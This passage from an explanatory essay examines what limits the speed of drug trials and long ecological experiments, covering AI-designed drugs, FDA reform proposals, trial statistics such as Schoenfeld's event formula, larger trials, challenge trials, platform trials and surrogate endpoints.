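Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is the clearest case of AI design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Santoro reports that Insilico took about 18 months to go from choosing a protein to having a molecule ready for safety tests, work that traditionally took four to six years. Insilico's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the first human tests began 30 months after the project started. The company therefore saved several years,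 all before anyone took the drug. Rentosertib had positive mid-stage results in 2025. In the same year, another company, Recursion, dropped its leading AI-discovered drug because early signs of a benefit did not last.

Santoro describes 2026 as the year in which the first sizeable group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase III, and at the time of writing none had won approval. Zasocitinib had met its Phase III goals by then, so whether an AI-designed drug has passed this stage depends on whether zasocitinib counts as one. Its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation, which calculates how a molecule will behave from physical laws instead of learning from examples. Nimbus Therapeutics, which developed the drug before Takeda, says that it combines such methods with machine learning. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI can "massively increase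 the throughput" of compounds that researchers design and screen, work that also came before the trials.

Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger began working together on the drug's target, an immune-system enzyme, in 2016. The enzyme closely resembles three others, which the drug had to avoid blocking. According to Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, the team first aimed at one part of the enzyme, then switched to another after promising data appeared in the literature. Their simulations could help them fit a molecule to either part, but they needed other people's experiments to find the better one. Nimbus had been too optimistic about computer-aided design before. Its chief executive, Jeb Keiper, recalls that the founders planned to produce five drug candidates in two years but produced one in five years.

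Extrapolations reports that Takeda agreed in December 2022 to buy zasocitinib for $4 billion up front, after a successful mid-stage trial with 259 people. The Phase III results followed three years later. In a further trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, compared with 14% for its closest competitor. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA has given the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027. That will be about eleven years after the joint project began, near the lower end of the 10 to 15 years that Santoro gives for drug development.

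The decision will come about fifteen months after Takeda announced its Phase III results. The company may have needed part of that time to complete the longer follow-up. The rest is for preparing and reviewing the application, neither of which depends on how fast a patient's skin heals.

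## The view that institutions cause much of the delay

Teslo most wants to cut delays such as preparing and reviewing applications. She compares drug trials with housing in London, where builders have had the technology for centuries but planning rules and local opposition stop them from using it. AI can help an architect draw a better floor plan, but the house still needs permission. Similarly, a company with an excellent molecule still has to sign contracts with hospitals, satisfy regulators and find patients. The Clinical Trial Abundance project, which she co-founded, campaigns for reforms to make trials faster and cheaper.

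Teslo thinks AI can already save some time by drafting documents, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials, but she expects little change in the overall length of trials without deep regulatory reform. She gives mostly institutional reasons for the 12 years it took to get bone density accepted as a surrogate endpoint. Each company held its own trial data, nobody had much incentive to pay for work that would benefit every company, and the FDA's procedure was long and opaque.

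Published averages tend to hide such delays. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average time from the start of Phase I to approval in 2011–2020 as 10.5 years: 2.3 for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for regulatory review. Because these four figures add up to the total, the figures for the phases must include any time between trials, and patients in Phase II did not necessarily take the drug for 3.6 years.

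### What the 45% counts

Marty Makary, who led the FDA until May 2026, told reporters on 28 April that 45% of the time between the start of Phase I and the application for approval is "dead time", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA unveils plan for real-time review of clinical trial data*. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) gives the figure as an average, and Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge* later repeated it as "almost half".

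Makary did not name a study. In a podcast recorded the same day, FDA's *The Power of Real-Time Clinical Trials*, he introduced the number by saying "we saw a statistic". He defined dead time as time when no clinical trial is under way. Healthcare Brew's *Experts are cautiously excited about 'real-time' FDA clinical trials* quotes him giving the same definition at the press conference and adding that staff spend this time on "paperwork and other tasks".

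Makary counts the time when no trial is running as dead time, but this is not the same as time spent on paperwork. His definition leaves out the great deal of paperwork that staff do during trials. It also includes time between trials when they may be doing necessary work, such as manufacturing the drug for the next one. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, also contains a figure of 45%. That figure is the share of changes to trial plans that companies could have at least partly avoided, so it does not support Makary's claim.

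Published measurements of the gaps are much lower. Schiller testified to a US Senate committee that the average time from the start of Phase I to the application is nine years. If 45% of that were dead time, an average drug would spend about 49 months with no trial running. But Drug Store News reports that the data company IQVIA estimated the gaps between trials at 17 months for a typical programme in 2024. Clinical development took 8.9 years in total that year, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), so the gaps made up about 16% of it.

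Makary's definition includes the time between the end of the last trial and the application, which IQVIA may not count as a gap between trials. To explain the difference between the two figures, however, that period would have to average about 32 months, which seems far too long. Unless someone produces the study behind Makary's number, about a sixth is a better estimate of the share of time between trials.

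The estimated benefit of reform depends heavily on which figure is used. Removing 45% of nine years would leave about five years, making the process 1.8 times as fast, while removing a sixth would leave seven and a half years, making it 1.2 times as fast.

Even so, the gaps are a good example of delay that nature does not impose, because their length has changed too quickly for biology to explain. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (2021), in Applied Clinical Trials, describes Tufts University research on drugs approved between 2008 and 2018. Among drugs without an expedited review, 82% had a gap between Phase II and Phase III, which averaged 17 months. The average gap was 12 months for drugs approved up to 2013 and 21.6 months for those approved later. The IQVIA Institute reports that its figure for whole programmes peaked at 32 months in 2022, during the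 pandemic, had almost halved by 2024, and rose by three months in 2025.

One company told the Tufts team that it spent an estimated four to five months of these gaps going back and forth with regulators and settling the plan for Phase III. Executives at other companies said that they had collected the wrong data in Phase II or had struggled to agree among themselves. Manufacturing caused some of the delay too, because companies want to test the version of a drug that they will eventually sell, and scaling up production can take months or even years. Better planning would let them start scaling up earlier, but cutting paperwork would not make the process itself faster.

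### One drug's last 51 months

The psoriasis pill zasocitinib shows that following patients may take up only a small part of a drug's development time. The FDA's decision is expected 51 months after Takeda agreed to buy the drug, but the main Phase III results needed only 16 weeks of follow-up.

The published dates do not separate every stage, but typical durations can be used to estimate some of the missing ones. HHS cites data showing that hospitals often take well over 160 days to open a trial, against a recommended 90. The median time to enrol patients passed 16 months in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026). The FDA normally takes eight months from submission to complete a priority review of a new drug, so Takeda probably applied around July 2026, seven months after it announced the results.

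| Stage for zasocitinib | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 5 | Typical figure |
| Recruitment | 16 | Typical figure |
| Follow-up to the main result | 4 | The trials' own design |
| Gap before Phase III, analysis and other time up to the results | 11 | What remains of the 36 months |
| Preparing the application | 7 | Estimated from the review date |
| Review | 8 | Usual length of a priority review |

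The split is rough, and some stages overlap, since the first patients can finish their 16 weeks before the last ones enrol. But the total is firm, and the follow-up for the main result is less than a tenth of it. Even the full 60 weeks of the longer trial, which the FDA may want for evidence on safety and lasting benefit, would be only about 27% of the total.

Institutions can move much faster when they have a strong reason to. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020 and gave it to the first volunteer 63 days later. Few companies can expect a government to treat their drug as an emergency, and Moderna had worked on similar vaccines before. Still, human biology was the same in 2020, so the usual start-up time is not a biological minimum.

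### Which delays the reforms would cut

In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the organisers have notified the regulator. The regulator can inspect or stop a trial, but does not repeat the committee's scientific review. Teslo wants the United States to adopt a similar system for most Phase I trials. She says Australian sites can start giving patients a drug in about half the time American sites take, though her evidence comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. HHS says trials in Australia begin within 70 days of a final plan.

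Replacing permission with notification would not by itself save much time in the United States. To start testing a drug in people, a company files an investigational new drug application and may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives it. Most of the delay comes before and after those 30 days. HHS found that companies file on average 380 days after they first ask to meet the FDA about an application, and that ethics review and contracts can then take up to 13 months. PharmTech's *Reasons to Pay Attention to Makary's Comments* (2026) reports that Makary also blamed hospital contracts and duplicate ethics reviews for delays.

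Part of the 380 days goes on necessary work, such as making the drug and testing its safety in animals. But HHS thinks companies often do more than they need to, because the FDA has never clearly stated what it requires for a first trial. Some submit long-term data on how well the drug keeps, when data covering the length of the trial would do. The FDA has now published clearer requirements, which it predicts can save 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a company that tried three drugs, one after another, would save that time on each, for a total of one and a half to three years.

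The FDA is also trying to have companies and reviewers do more of this work in parallel. In the Expedited IND pilot, research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA reviews each part as it is finished. Ethics review and hospital preparations can go on at the same time. The FDA launched the pilot on 15 September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*) and stopped taking applications on 30 October. It is too early to know whether the drugs chosen will reach patients sooner.

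#### Trials that report as they go

Makary announced his 45% figure along with a different reform, real-time trials, which are meant to shorten the gaps between phases. Normally, hospitals send data to the company, which checks and analyses them before submitting them to the FDA. In a real-time trial, the FDA sees agreed safety signals and outcomes while the trial is running. The FDA hopes this will let it decide sooner whether a drug can move to the next phase, and eventually let one trial run straight into the next. AstraZeneca is testing the method in a Phase II trial for mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen is testing it in an early trial for small-cell lung cancer.

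The technology has reportedly worked so far, in that the FDA received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, but this does not show that a drug will reach patients sooner. Companies in the pilot also still send the FDA their data in the usual way, so at first they have more reporting to do. The agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, spoke of cutting "20, 30, 40%" of overall trial time. Even if real-time data eliminated every gap between trials, it would save only about a sixth of that time, so the rest would have to come from faster work within the trials.

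In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), who have helped companies deal with the FDA, doubt that slow data are the main problem. They point out that raw data contain errors and can mislead until someone has checked them and found out what else happened to the patients. They consider meetings with the FDA "time well spent", because conversations have often resolved objections based on the data alone. They also ask how the FDA could discuss results with a company that is not supposed to know them until the trial ends.

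Their other worry is false positives. A researcher who tests a useless drug once, at the usual 5% threshold, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If the researcher tests the data five times as they accumulate and stops at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, but they have to agree in advance when to check and what would count as success.

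The FDA announced a broader pilot of AI in early trials before it had settled how to measure the benefit. Its *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) asked the public how to assess reductions in the time between Phase I and Phase II. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies and academics responded by asking the agency to clarify its goals. Without a baseline, the FDA could run a successful pilot and still not know how many months it had saved.

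HHS is considering going further and ending the traditional system of phases, according to Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*. Some companies already skip Phase I or combine it with Phase II. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* looked at drugs from nine companies, most of which took one of these routes. The median time from the first trial to approval was still 7.9 years, compared with an average of 10.5 years across all drugs. The sample is small and these drugs may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that most of the time remains even when the first two phases are merged.

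#### Fewer and larger trials

Two of the FDA's other changes concern late-stage trials. Companies have usually run two large trials to show that a drug works. A revised draft guidance explains when one rigorous trial, together with other supporting evidence, may be enough. If a company would have run the two trials one after the other, dropping one saves the full length of a trial. If it would have run them at the same time, as Takeda did with zasocitinib, dropping one saves money and requires fewer patients, but the follow-up takes just as long. Recruitment might be faster, because the company would need fewer people and would no longer have two trials competing for them.

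The second revised draft covers *master protocols*, shared plans for testing several drugs, or one drug in several diseases. These mainly save start-up time, because hospitals do not have to set up and negotiate a new trial for every comparison. A shared trial can also need fewer patients, for instance when several drugs share a placebo group. Patients still take just as long to respond to each drug.

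### The largest speed-up administration could give

The main objection to the institutional view is that even perfect administration would not shorten the follow-up period. The formula for a fixed wait gives the largest possible speed-up. Based on the typical figures above, a trial requires 5 months of start-up and 16 of recruitment, with a gap of 17 months before it and 16 months of regulatory review after it, for a total of 54 months. This total excludes the final analysis, which also takes companies some time.

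| | Three months of follow-up | Three years of follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Present total | 57 months | 90 months |
| Total if the other 54 months are halved | 30 months | 63 months |
| Speed-up from halving them | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Largest possible speed-up | 19 times | 2.5 times |

Ending all administrative delay could make the short trial 19 times faster, but the long one only two and a half times faster. Halving the delay is more realistic and would save 27 months in each trial. A patient waiting for an osteoporosis drug would benefit from getting it more than two years earlier, even if the trial that proves it prevents fractures still takes three years.

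The calculation overstates what reform could save because it treats all recruitment time as administrative. HHS blames slow recruitment partly on needlessly strict entry rules, overworked doctors and the cost to patients of taking part, all of which institutions could change. But a rare disease has few patients however well hospitals are run, and a trial in an acute illness has to wait for people to fall ill. However, large trials with long follow-up often need more than 16 months to recruit, so better organisation could save more time in those trials.

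Regulators need some of the 54 months to look for harm and ask questions. Stephanie Morain, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Fierce Biotech that she welcomes less administration but that patients also want new drugs to be safe and effective. She added that if a quick review lets a mediocre drug onto the market, other companies have less reason to develop a better one. The delay worth cutting is therefore the time that adds nothing to the evidence, such as when a second ethics committee asks the same questions as the first.

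### Experiments that end too early

In ecology, institutions more often cut experiments short than delay them, because the three- to five-year grants that Krebs complains of can end before slow effects appear. In the semiarid grassland experiment, nitrogen took more than four years to reduce the number of plant species, so a team with a three-year grant could have published a careful paper reporting no effect. At Konza, five years would have been just long enough to see three of the plant communities diverge, but not the one that took a decade.

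Researchers can string grants together, but they risk losing their funding at each renewal. The 42-year record from Cedar Creek would take fourteen three-year grants, with thirteen renewals. If each application had a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of winning all thirteen would be about 25% (0.9¹³). The US National Science Foundation's Long Term Ecological Research programme, which has supported both Konza and Cedar Creek, works in six-year cycles. Over 42 years, that means six renewals and, at the same success rate, a 53% chance of winning them all. The 90% is only an illustration, but longer grants improve the odds even when each application is no more likely to succeed.

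Long-running sites in the United States have recently faced more direct threats. In July 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would merge the Forest Service's regional research stations into one in Colorado. Those stations oversee experimental forests such as Hubbard Brook in New Hampshire, where scientists have kept records since the 1950s. The White House's 2026 budget request also proposed ending nearly all funding for the service's research apart from its national forest inventory, but Congress kept the research funded.

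A drug company that loses a year to paperwork can usually run the same trial a year later, but if a forest site closes for a year, nobody can go back and measure that year's growth. An interruption also changes the experiment itself when a treatment has to be repeated every year, as with the nitrogen at Konza. To replace a plot fertilised since 1986, a team would have to start a new plot and wait another four decades.

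## Can more patients replace more years?

Adding more ecologists to a prairie experiment doesn't shorten the wait for each year of data. Researchers who are waiting for heart attacks can sometimes finish sooner by recruiting more patients, because twice as many patients have about twice as many heart attacks. In principle, a company could recruit ten times as many people and finish in about a tenth of the time. A short calculation shows why this works for some questions and fails for others.

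### Counting events instead of years

Event-driven trials end after a set number of outcomes, or events, such as heart attacks, so their planners have to work out how many events they need. Researchers compare the treated and control groups by *hazard*, the rate at which people who have not yet had the event are having it. The *hazard ratio* is the treated group's hazard divided by the control group's. If it is 0.8, the hazard of a heart attack is 20% lower in the treated group.

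Even if the true ratio is 0.8, the measured one varies by chance from trial to trial. With two groups of equal size, the natural logarithm of the measured ratio has a standard error of about 2 ÷ √d, where d is the number of events in both groups together. A result is significant at the usual two-sided 5% level if this logarithm is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 90% of trials to get that far, the true value has to lie another 1.28 standard errors out. Solving for d gives Schoenfeld's formula, named after the statistician who proposed it in 1983:

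Events needed = 4 × (z for significance + z for power)² ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

For a hazard ratio of 0.8, the formula gives 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.223², or about 844 events. For a ratio of 0.5, it gives about 88. *Asymptotic validity of Schoenfeld's sample size formula* (2026) points out that the formula suits modest effects best, because the classical derivation calculates the information in the data as though the treatment had no effect.

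The formula includes neither the number of patients nor the number of years. As a result, Zhang and Hattori (2026) point out in *Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events*, a trial keeps its statistical power even if planners misjudge how often patients will have events, though it may take longer than they expected. Staff can also count events without knowing who received the drug, so they can decide when to stop without seeing which group is doing better.

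This happened in Lp(a)HORIZON, a trial of the drug pelacarsen, which lowers an inherited blood particle linked to heart disease. The trial was to continue until 993 heart attacks, strokes and similar events had occurred, according to epocrates' *First major trial of Lp(a) lowering fails to cut CV events* (2026). After the last of some 8,300 patients enrolled, Ionis (2022), Novartis's partner on the drug, expected results in 2025. Ionis (2025) moved the date to the first half of 2026 because of the rate at which events were accumulating. Novartis announced the result in September 2026.

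The number of patients needed to produce the events depends on how ill the patients are. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the example of a heart failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, which needs 1,548 deaths or hospital admissions. About 54% of such patients die or are admitted during the trial, so about 2,900 patients are enough.

Most preventive drugs are for healthier people. If 2% of the control group have an event each year and the drug's hazard ratio is 0.8, the rate across both groups is about 1.8%. At that rate, a trial that enrolls everyone on the same day takes 4.9 years to reach 844 events with 10,000 people, and less than six months with 100,000.

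### What a response lag does to a large trial

Now suppose the drug does nothing for two years and then lowers the hazard by 20%. Events in those two years contain no information about the benefit, so the researchers need 844 events after the second year.

| People in the trial | Follow-up if the drug works at once | Follow-up with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |
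| 100,000 | 5.6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | 17 days | 2 years and 18 days |

Adding people brings the length of the trial closer to two years but never below it. The right-hand column optimistically assumes that the researchers know how long the lag is and leave out events that happen during it. If they count every event from the first day, the uninformative early events dilute the later ones, and the trial of 100,000 people takes about 3.3 years.

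An event-driven trial can miss a real benefit if its planners ignore the lag. With 100,000 people, the 844th event would occur after about five months, and the researchers would stop, find no difference and probably abandon a drug that works. With 10,000 people, the same number of events would take 4.7 years, and the longer follow-up would give the trial about a 40% chance of detecting the benefit. Planners therefore often set a minimum follow-up as well as a number of events. The minimum in Lp(a)HORIZON was two and a half years.

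In the first three years of the Auckland bone trial, women on zoledronate broke bones outside the spine at 0.83 times the placebo rate. Detecting a ratio of 0.83 takes about 1,210 fractures, and the trial's 2,000 women had 154 in that time, so a three-year trial would have needed about 16,000 women if all fractures were independent. It would have needed somewhat more because some women had several fractures, and Zhang and Hattori warn that a trial can be underpowered if its planners treat repeated events in one person as independent. The larger trial would have shown that the drug prevents about one fracture in six, while the real trial went on to find a 60% reduction in years four to six.

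### The same drug with more people or more time

Two trials of evolocumab, an injection that lowers cholesterol, come close to directly testing whether more patients can replace more years. *Management of Dyslipidemia in Type 2 Diabetes* describes FOURIER, which enrolled 27,564 patients with heart or artery disease and followed them for a median of 2.2 years. VESALIUS-CV followed fewer than half as many people (12,257) for more than twice as long (a median of 4.6 years), according to *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* (2025). Multiplying people by median years gives similar amounts of observation for the two trials, roughly 61,000 patient-years for FOURIER and 56,000 for VESALIUS-CV.

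Replacing years with patients worked well for heart attacks and strokes. FOURIER showed a 20% reduction in a combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and VESALIUS-CV showed a 25% reduction in a very similar count. An investigator on VESALIUS-CV told Pharmacy Times that the longer follow-up probably revealed the larger effect. That is plausible, since the benefit in FOURIER seemed to grow with time. But the margins of error of the two results overlap widely, and the patients differed, since nobody in VESALIUS-CV had already had a heart attack or stroke.

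FOURIER, the larger and shorter trial, showed no reduction in cardiovascular deaths after 2.2 years (hazard ratio 1.05). Researchers then gave evolocumab to some patients from both groups and followed them for a median of five more years. *Evolving Concepts of the SCORE System* reports that during this extension, patients who had taken evolocumab from the start had 23% fewer cardiovascular deaths than those who had started on placebo. Both groups had the same cholesterol levels within 12 weeks of the switch, so the difference presumably came from the earlier years of treatment. With ten times as many patients, FOURIER would have measured the effect on deaths at 2.2 years very precisely, but that effect might have been close to zero.

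### The COVID-19 vaccine trial

In the trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, recruiting more people saved an unusual amount of time. Between 27 July and 14 November 2020, researchers assigned about 43,500 people to two doses of vaccine or placebo. By the end of that period they had counted 170 cases of COVID-19 that began at least seven days after the second dose. Of these, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, giving an efficacy of 95%.

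They had observed people for a total of about 4,400 person-years after that seventh day, an average of about six and a half weeks each. With 1,000 participants instead of tens of thousands, the same amount of observation would have taken more than four years.

All the conditions for replacing more years with more patients were present. The virus was spreading fast, and the placebo group had cases at a rate of about 7% a year. The effect was very large, so researchers needed few cases to detect it. The response lag was also short, with signs of protection from about 12 days after the first dose. Even so, each participant's cases counted towards the main result only after 28 days, and a larger trial would not have shortened that wait.

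When regulators first authorised the BNT162b2 Covid-19 vaccine, its trial could not show how long protection would last. According to *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), there were no data beyond two months after vaccination. Enrolling a million participants would not have helped, because none would have been vaccinated for longer. Longer follow-up showed that efficacy fell from about 96% in the first two months after the second dose to about 84% after four months.

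Vaccinating more people does make rare harms detectable, provided that the harm comes soon after the injection. About 21,700 people received the vaccine in the original analysis. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, there is only about a 20% chance that any of them would have it. Researchers would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing one case, and a single case would be hard to distinguish from ordinary illness. Doctors recognised inflammation of the heart muscle as a rare side effect of this type of vaccine in 2021, after millions of people had received it.

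Authorisation also made the question about duration harder to answer. Once a vaccine is known to work, it is difficult to justify withholding it from the placebo group, so those participants were soon offered it. Researchers could still compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated later, but they no longer had an unvaccinated group to follow for years.

### A benefit that grew for 23 years

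Few trials have been as large and as long as the European prostate cancer screening trial, which began in 1993. It compared men invited for repeated blood tests with men who were not invited. The tests measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level is often raised in men with prostate cancer. The trial's main analysis covers about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries.

*A 16-yr Follow-up of the European Randomized study of Screening* (Hugosson, Roobol and colleagues, 2019) recalculated the earlier results by cutting off every man's follow-up at the same number of years. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reported the final results after a median follow-up of 23 years.

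| Years of follow-up | Prostate cancer death rate, invited ÷ not invited | Deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited | Men invited per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 1,947 |
| 11 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 962 |
| 13 | 0.79 | 1.4 | 742 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 570 |
| 23 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 456 |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others. Roobol and colleagues report 628 men invited per death prevented after 16 years, rather than the table's 570, so the benefit may have grown a little more between 16 and 23 years than the table suggests. Older reports also differ. The ASCO Post's *ERSPC 13-Year Follow-up* gives 1,410 at nine years, from an analysis that did not cut off follow-up at that point, but the trend is the same in every version.

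Even with 162,000 men, the difference after nine years fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Only 471 men had died of prostate cancer by then. By Schoenfeld's formula, the trial needed 844 deaths if the true ratio is 0.8, and it passed that number between years 11 and 13. With twice as many men, the trial would probably have shown by year nine whether screening prevents any deaths.

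More patients could not have shown how many deaths screening would eventually prevent. After nine years the benefit was about a quarter of what it was after 23. The ratio of harm to benefit changed even more. Screening leads to extra diagnoses, some of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treatment can have lasting side effects. Hugosson and colleagues calculated 76 extra diagnoses for every death prevented at nine years and 18 at 16 years. By 23 years the figure was 12. A health service could reasonably reject screening on the nine-year figures and accept it on the later ones.

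The slow growth is plausibly due to the disease itself. Many of the cancers screening finds would take well over a decade to kill. Screening also did less for men whose cancer was already advanced at their first test. A very high PSA level, which usually means the disease is incurable, was present in 9.9% of cancers found in the first round and 4.1% of those found in the second. Preventing deaths therefore depended partly on later rounds, which in most countries came four years apart.

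Between years 16 and 23, the number of deaths prevented kept rising, but the death rates of the two groups moved closer together. The rates may have converged because most men had stopped being screened, so later cancers were about equally dangerous in both groups. The number of deaths prevented also kept rising in a separate analysis of the men in Gothenburg. According to *Variation in harms and benefits of prostate‐specific antigen screening for prostate cancer*, the number of men invited per death prevented there fell from 243 after 18 years to 217 after 22.

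### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Most people in a vaccine trial are never exposed to the germ during the trial, which is why such trials are so large. In a *deliberate-infection trial*, also called a human challenge trial, researchers expose every volunteer to the germ, so they don't have to wait for natural exposure.

In the first such study of COVID-19, in Britain in 2021, researchers put a small dose of the virus into the noses of young, healthy volunteers. Of the 34 whose results they analysed, 18 became infected, most within a few days. At that rate, about 300 unvaccinated volunteers would produce as many infections as there were cases in the whole placebo group of the Pfizer-BioNTech trial. But the study began only after that trial had reported. Its organisers first had to manufacture a strain of the virus, obtain ethical approval and prepare isolation rooms. During a fast epidemic,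 an ordinary large trial may well finish first. Deliberate infection saves more time when a disease is rare or its outbreaks are hard to predict.

Cholera is one such disease for travellers from rich countries. The FDA licensed the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 based on a deliberate-infection trial with 197 volunteers. The vaccine was about 90% effective in people who drank the bacteria ten days after vaccination and about 80% effective in those who drank them after three months. Deliberate infection meant the researchers didn't have to wait for volunteers to be exposed naturally, but they still had to wait three months to measure how much protection remained by then.

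The method can be used only when doctors can reliably cure the infection or the risk to volunteers is very low. Volunteers are usually young and healthy, so their results may not apply to the frail people who most need a vaccine, and a few hundred volunteers reveal almost nothing about rare harms. There is no equivalent for chronic diseases. Giving a volunteer prostate cancer would be unethical, and the disease would still take many years to cause death.

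### Sharing a control group

A *platform trial* tests several treatments against one shared control group and can add or drop treatments as it goes. The FDA's guidance on master protocols covers this design. If each comparison needs 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 controls, testing four treatments in separate trials takes 8,000 people, while a platform trial takes 5,000. A larger control group can reduce the total further, because every comparison uses it. With 1,500 controls and 750 patients on each treatment, the comparisons are just as precise and the total falls to 4,500.

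If patients are scarce, needing 44% fewer of them can save a lot of recruitment time, but it doesn't make each patient's outcome come sooner. *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* describes the statistics of an event-driven platform, in which the test of each drug depends on the number of events in that drug's group and in the control group. Testing a drug that joins the platform late still requires waiting for that drug's own patients to have events.

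Sharing controls also creates statistical problems. If the control group does badly by chance, every drug looks better than it is, so false positives tend to occur together. Publishing the result for one drug reveals how the controls are doing while other drugs are still being tested against them. Researchers who know this could, even unintentionally, change the rest of the trial in ways that raise the risk of a false positive.

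RECOVERY, a British platform trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, shows how fast the design can be in good conditions. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and in June its organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saves lives. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on the drug had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care. That month they also announced that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, had no benefit.

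Dexamethasone had a modest effect, reducing the death rate to about 0.83 times that of the controls. Detecting that ratio with two controls for every treated patient requires about 1,360 deaths, and the trial recorded 1,592. RECOVERY reached that number in three months because about a quarter of its patients died within four weeks and hospitals across the country enrolled patients using short forms and routine records. The shared infrastructure got the trial started quickly, but the fast answer also depended on how quickly the disease killed. A platform for osteoporosis drugs could share controls and paperwork in the same way, but it would still take years to record enough fractures.

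### Where the extra patients come from

The table of follow-up times assumed that everyone joins on the first day. Real trials fill slowly. VESALIUS-CV recruited its 12,257 people between June 2019 and November 2021, or about 5,100 a year. At that pace, a trial of 100,000 people would take almost 20 years to fill, although it would have enough events long before then. If recruitment never stops, the time to reach a given number of events is roughly:

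Time = √(2 × events needed ÷ (people recruited per year × yearly event rate))

With 844 events, 5,100 people a year and a rate of 1.8%, this comes to 4.3 years, by which time the trial would have about 22,000 participants. If recruitment stopped at 12,257 people, the trial would take about five years. The extra 10,000 people would save only nine months because many of them would join too late to add many events. Because of the square root, halving the time requires four times the recruitment rate. To finish in one year, the trial would need to recruit about 94,000 people a year, more than 18 times as many as VESALIUS-CV did.

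Researchers could instead choose patients at higher risk. Doubling the event rate has the same effect in the formula as doubling recruitment, and costs far less. But the result applies most directly to high-risk patients, and a doctor would have to judge whether it also holds for healthier ones. In a rare disease, neither approach helps much, because the trial may already include most of the patients who are willing to join.

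For many common diseases, money limits the size of a trial before the number of available patients does. By Teslo's figures, osteoporosis trials cost roughly $50,000 to $60,000 a person, so a trial of 100,000 people would cost at least $5 billion. A shorter trial would cost less than this because each person would need fewer visits, but staff would still have to find, examine and treat ten times as many people.

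A large, fast trial also exposes more people before anyone knows whether the drug is safe. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one person in 1,000 during the first weeks, and half the participants take it, about five people would have the reaction in a trial of 10,000 and about 50 in a trial of 100,000. The safety committee can stop the trial after the first few reactions when people join gradually, but if they all join at once, the reactions may already have happened by the time the committee meets.

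Adding patients also cannot remove the need to run trials one after another. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that pelacarsen lowered its target particle, lipoprotein(a), by 78% but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events. The trial took seven years and more than 8,300 patients in 42 countries. Amgen and Eli Lilly began testing their own drugs against the same particle before that result was known, and epocrates expects those trials to reach their main results in 2028 and 2029. Starting early saved the companies years, but it also means that thousands more patients are in trials of an idea that has just failed its first large test.

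Lp(a)HORIZON's failure leaves open the possibility that lowering lipoprotein(a) helps only if treatment starts earlier. A larger version of the trial could not have tested this, because people with high lipoprotein(a) have it from birth and the trial's patients had already had a heart attack, a stroke or serious artery disease. Amgen has opened a trial in people who have not yet had such an event. They have fewer events each year, so the trial needs more people or more time. If the benefit takes decades of treatment to appear, adding people will not make it appear sooner.

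## Can an early marker stand in for the outcome?

A blood test can show within weeks that pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), but it took a seven-year trial to find out that the drug did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. If regulators had accepted the blood level as a surrogate endpoint, the trial could have been much shorter, and they might well have approved a drug that did not help the trial's patients. Evolocumab lowers a different particle, the one that carries most of the cholesterol in the blood, and it did prevent heart attacks. People with high levels of either particle have more heart disease, so this correlation could not have shown which marker to trust.

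### A stricter test than correlation

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a marker should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether a treatment changes the marker is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome. Prentice, a statistician at a cancer research centre in Seattle, turned this into two conditions that have to hold throughout a trial:

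Rate of the outcome, given the marker and the treatment = rate of the outcome, given the marker alone

Rate of the outcome, given the marker ≠ rate of the outcome overall

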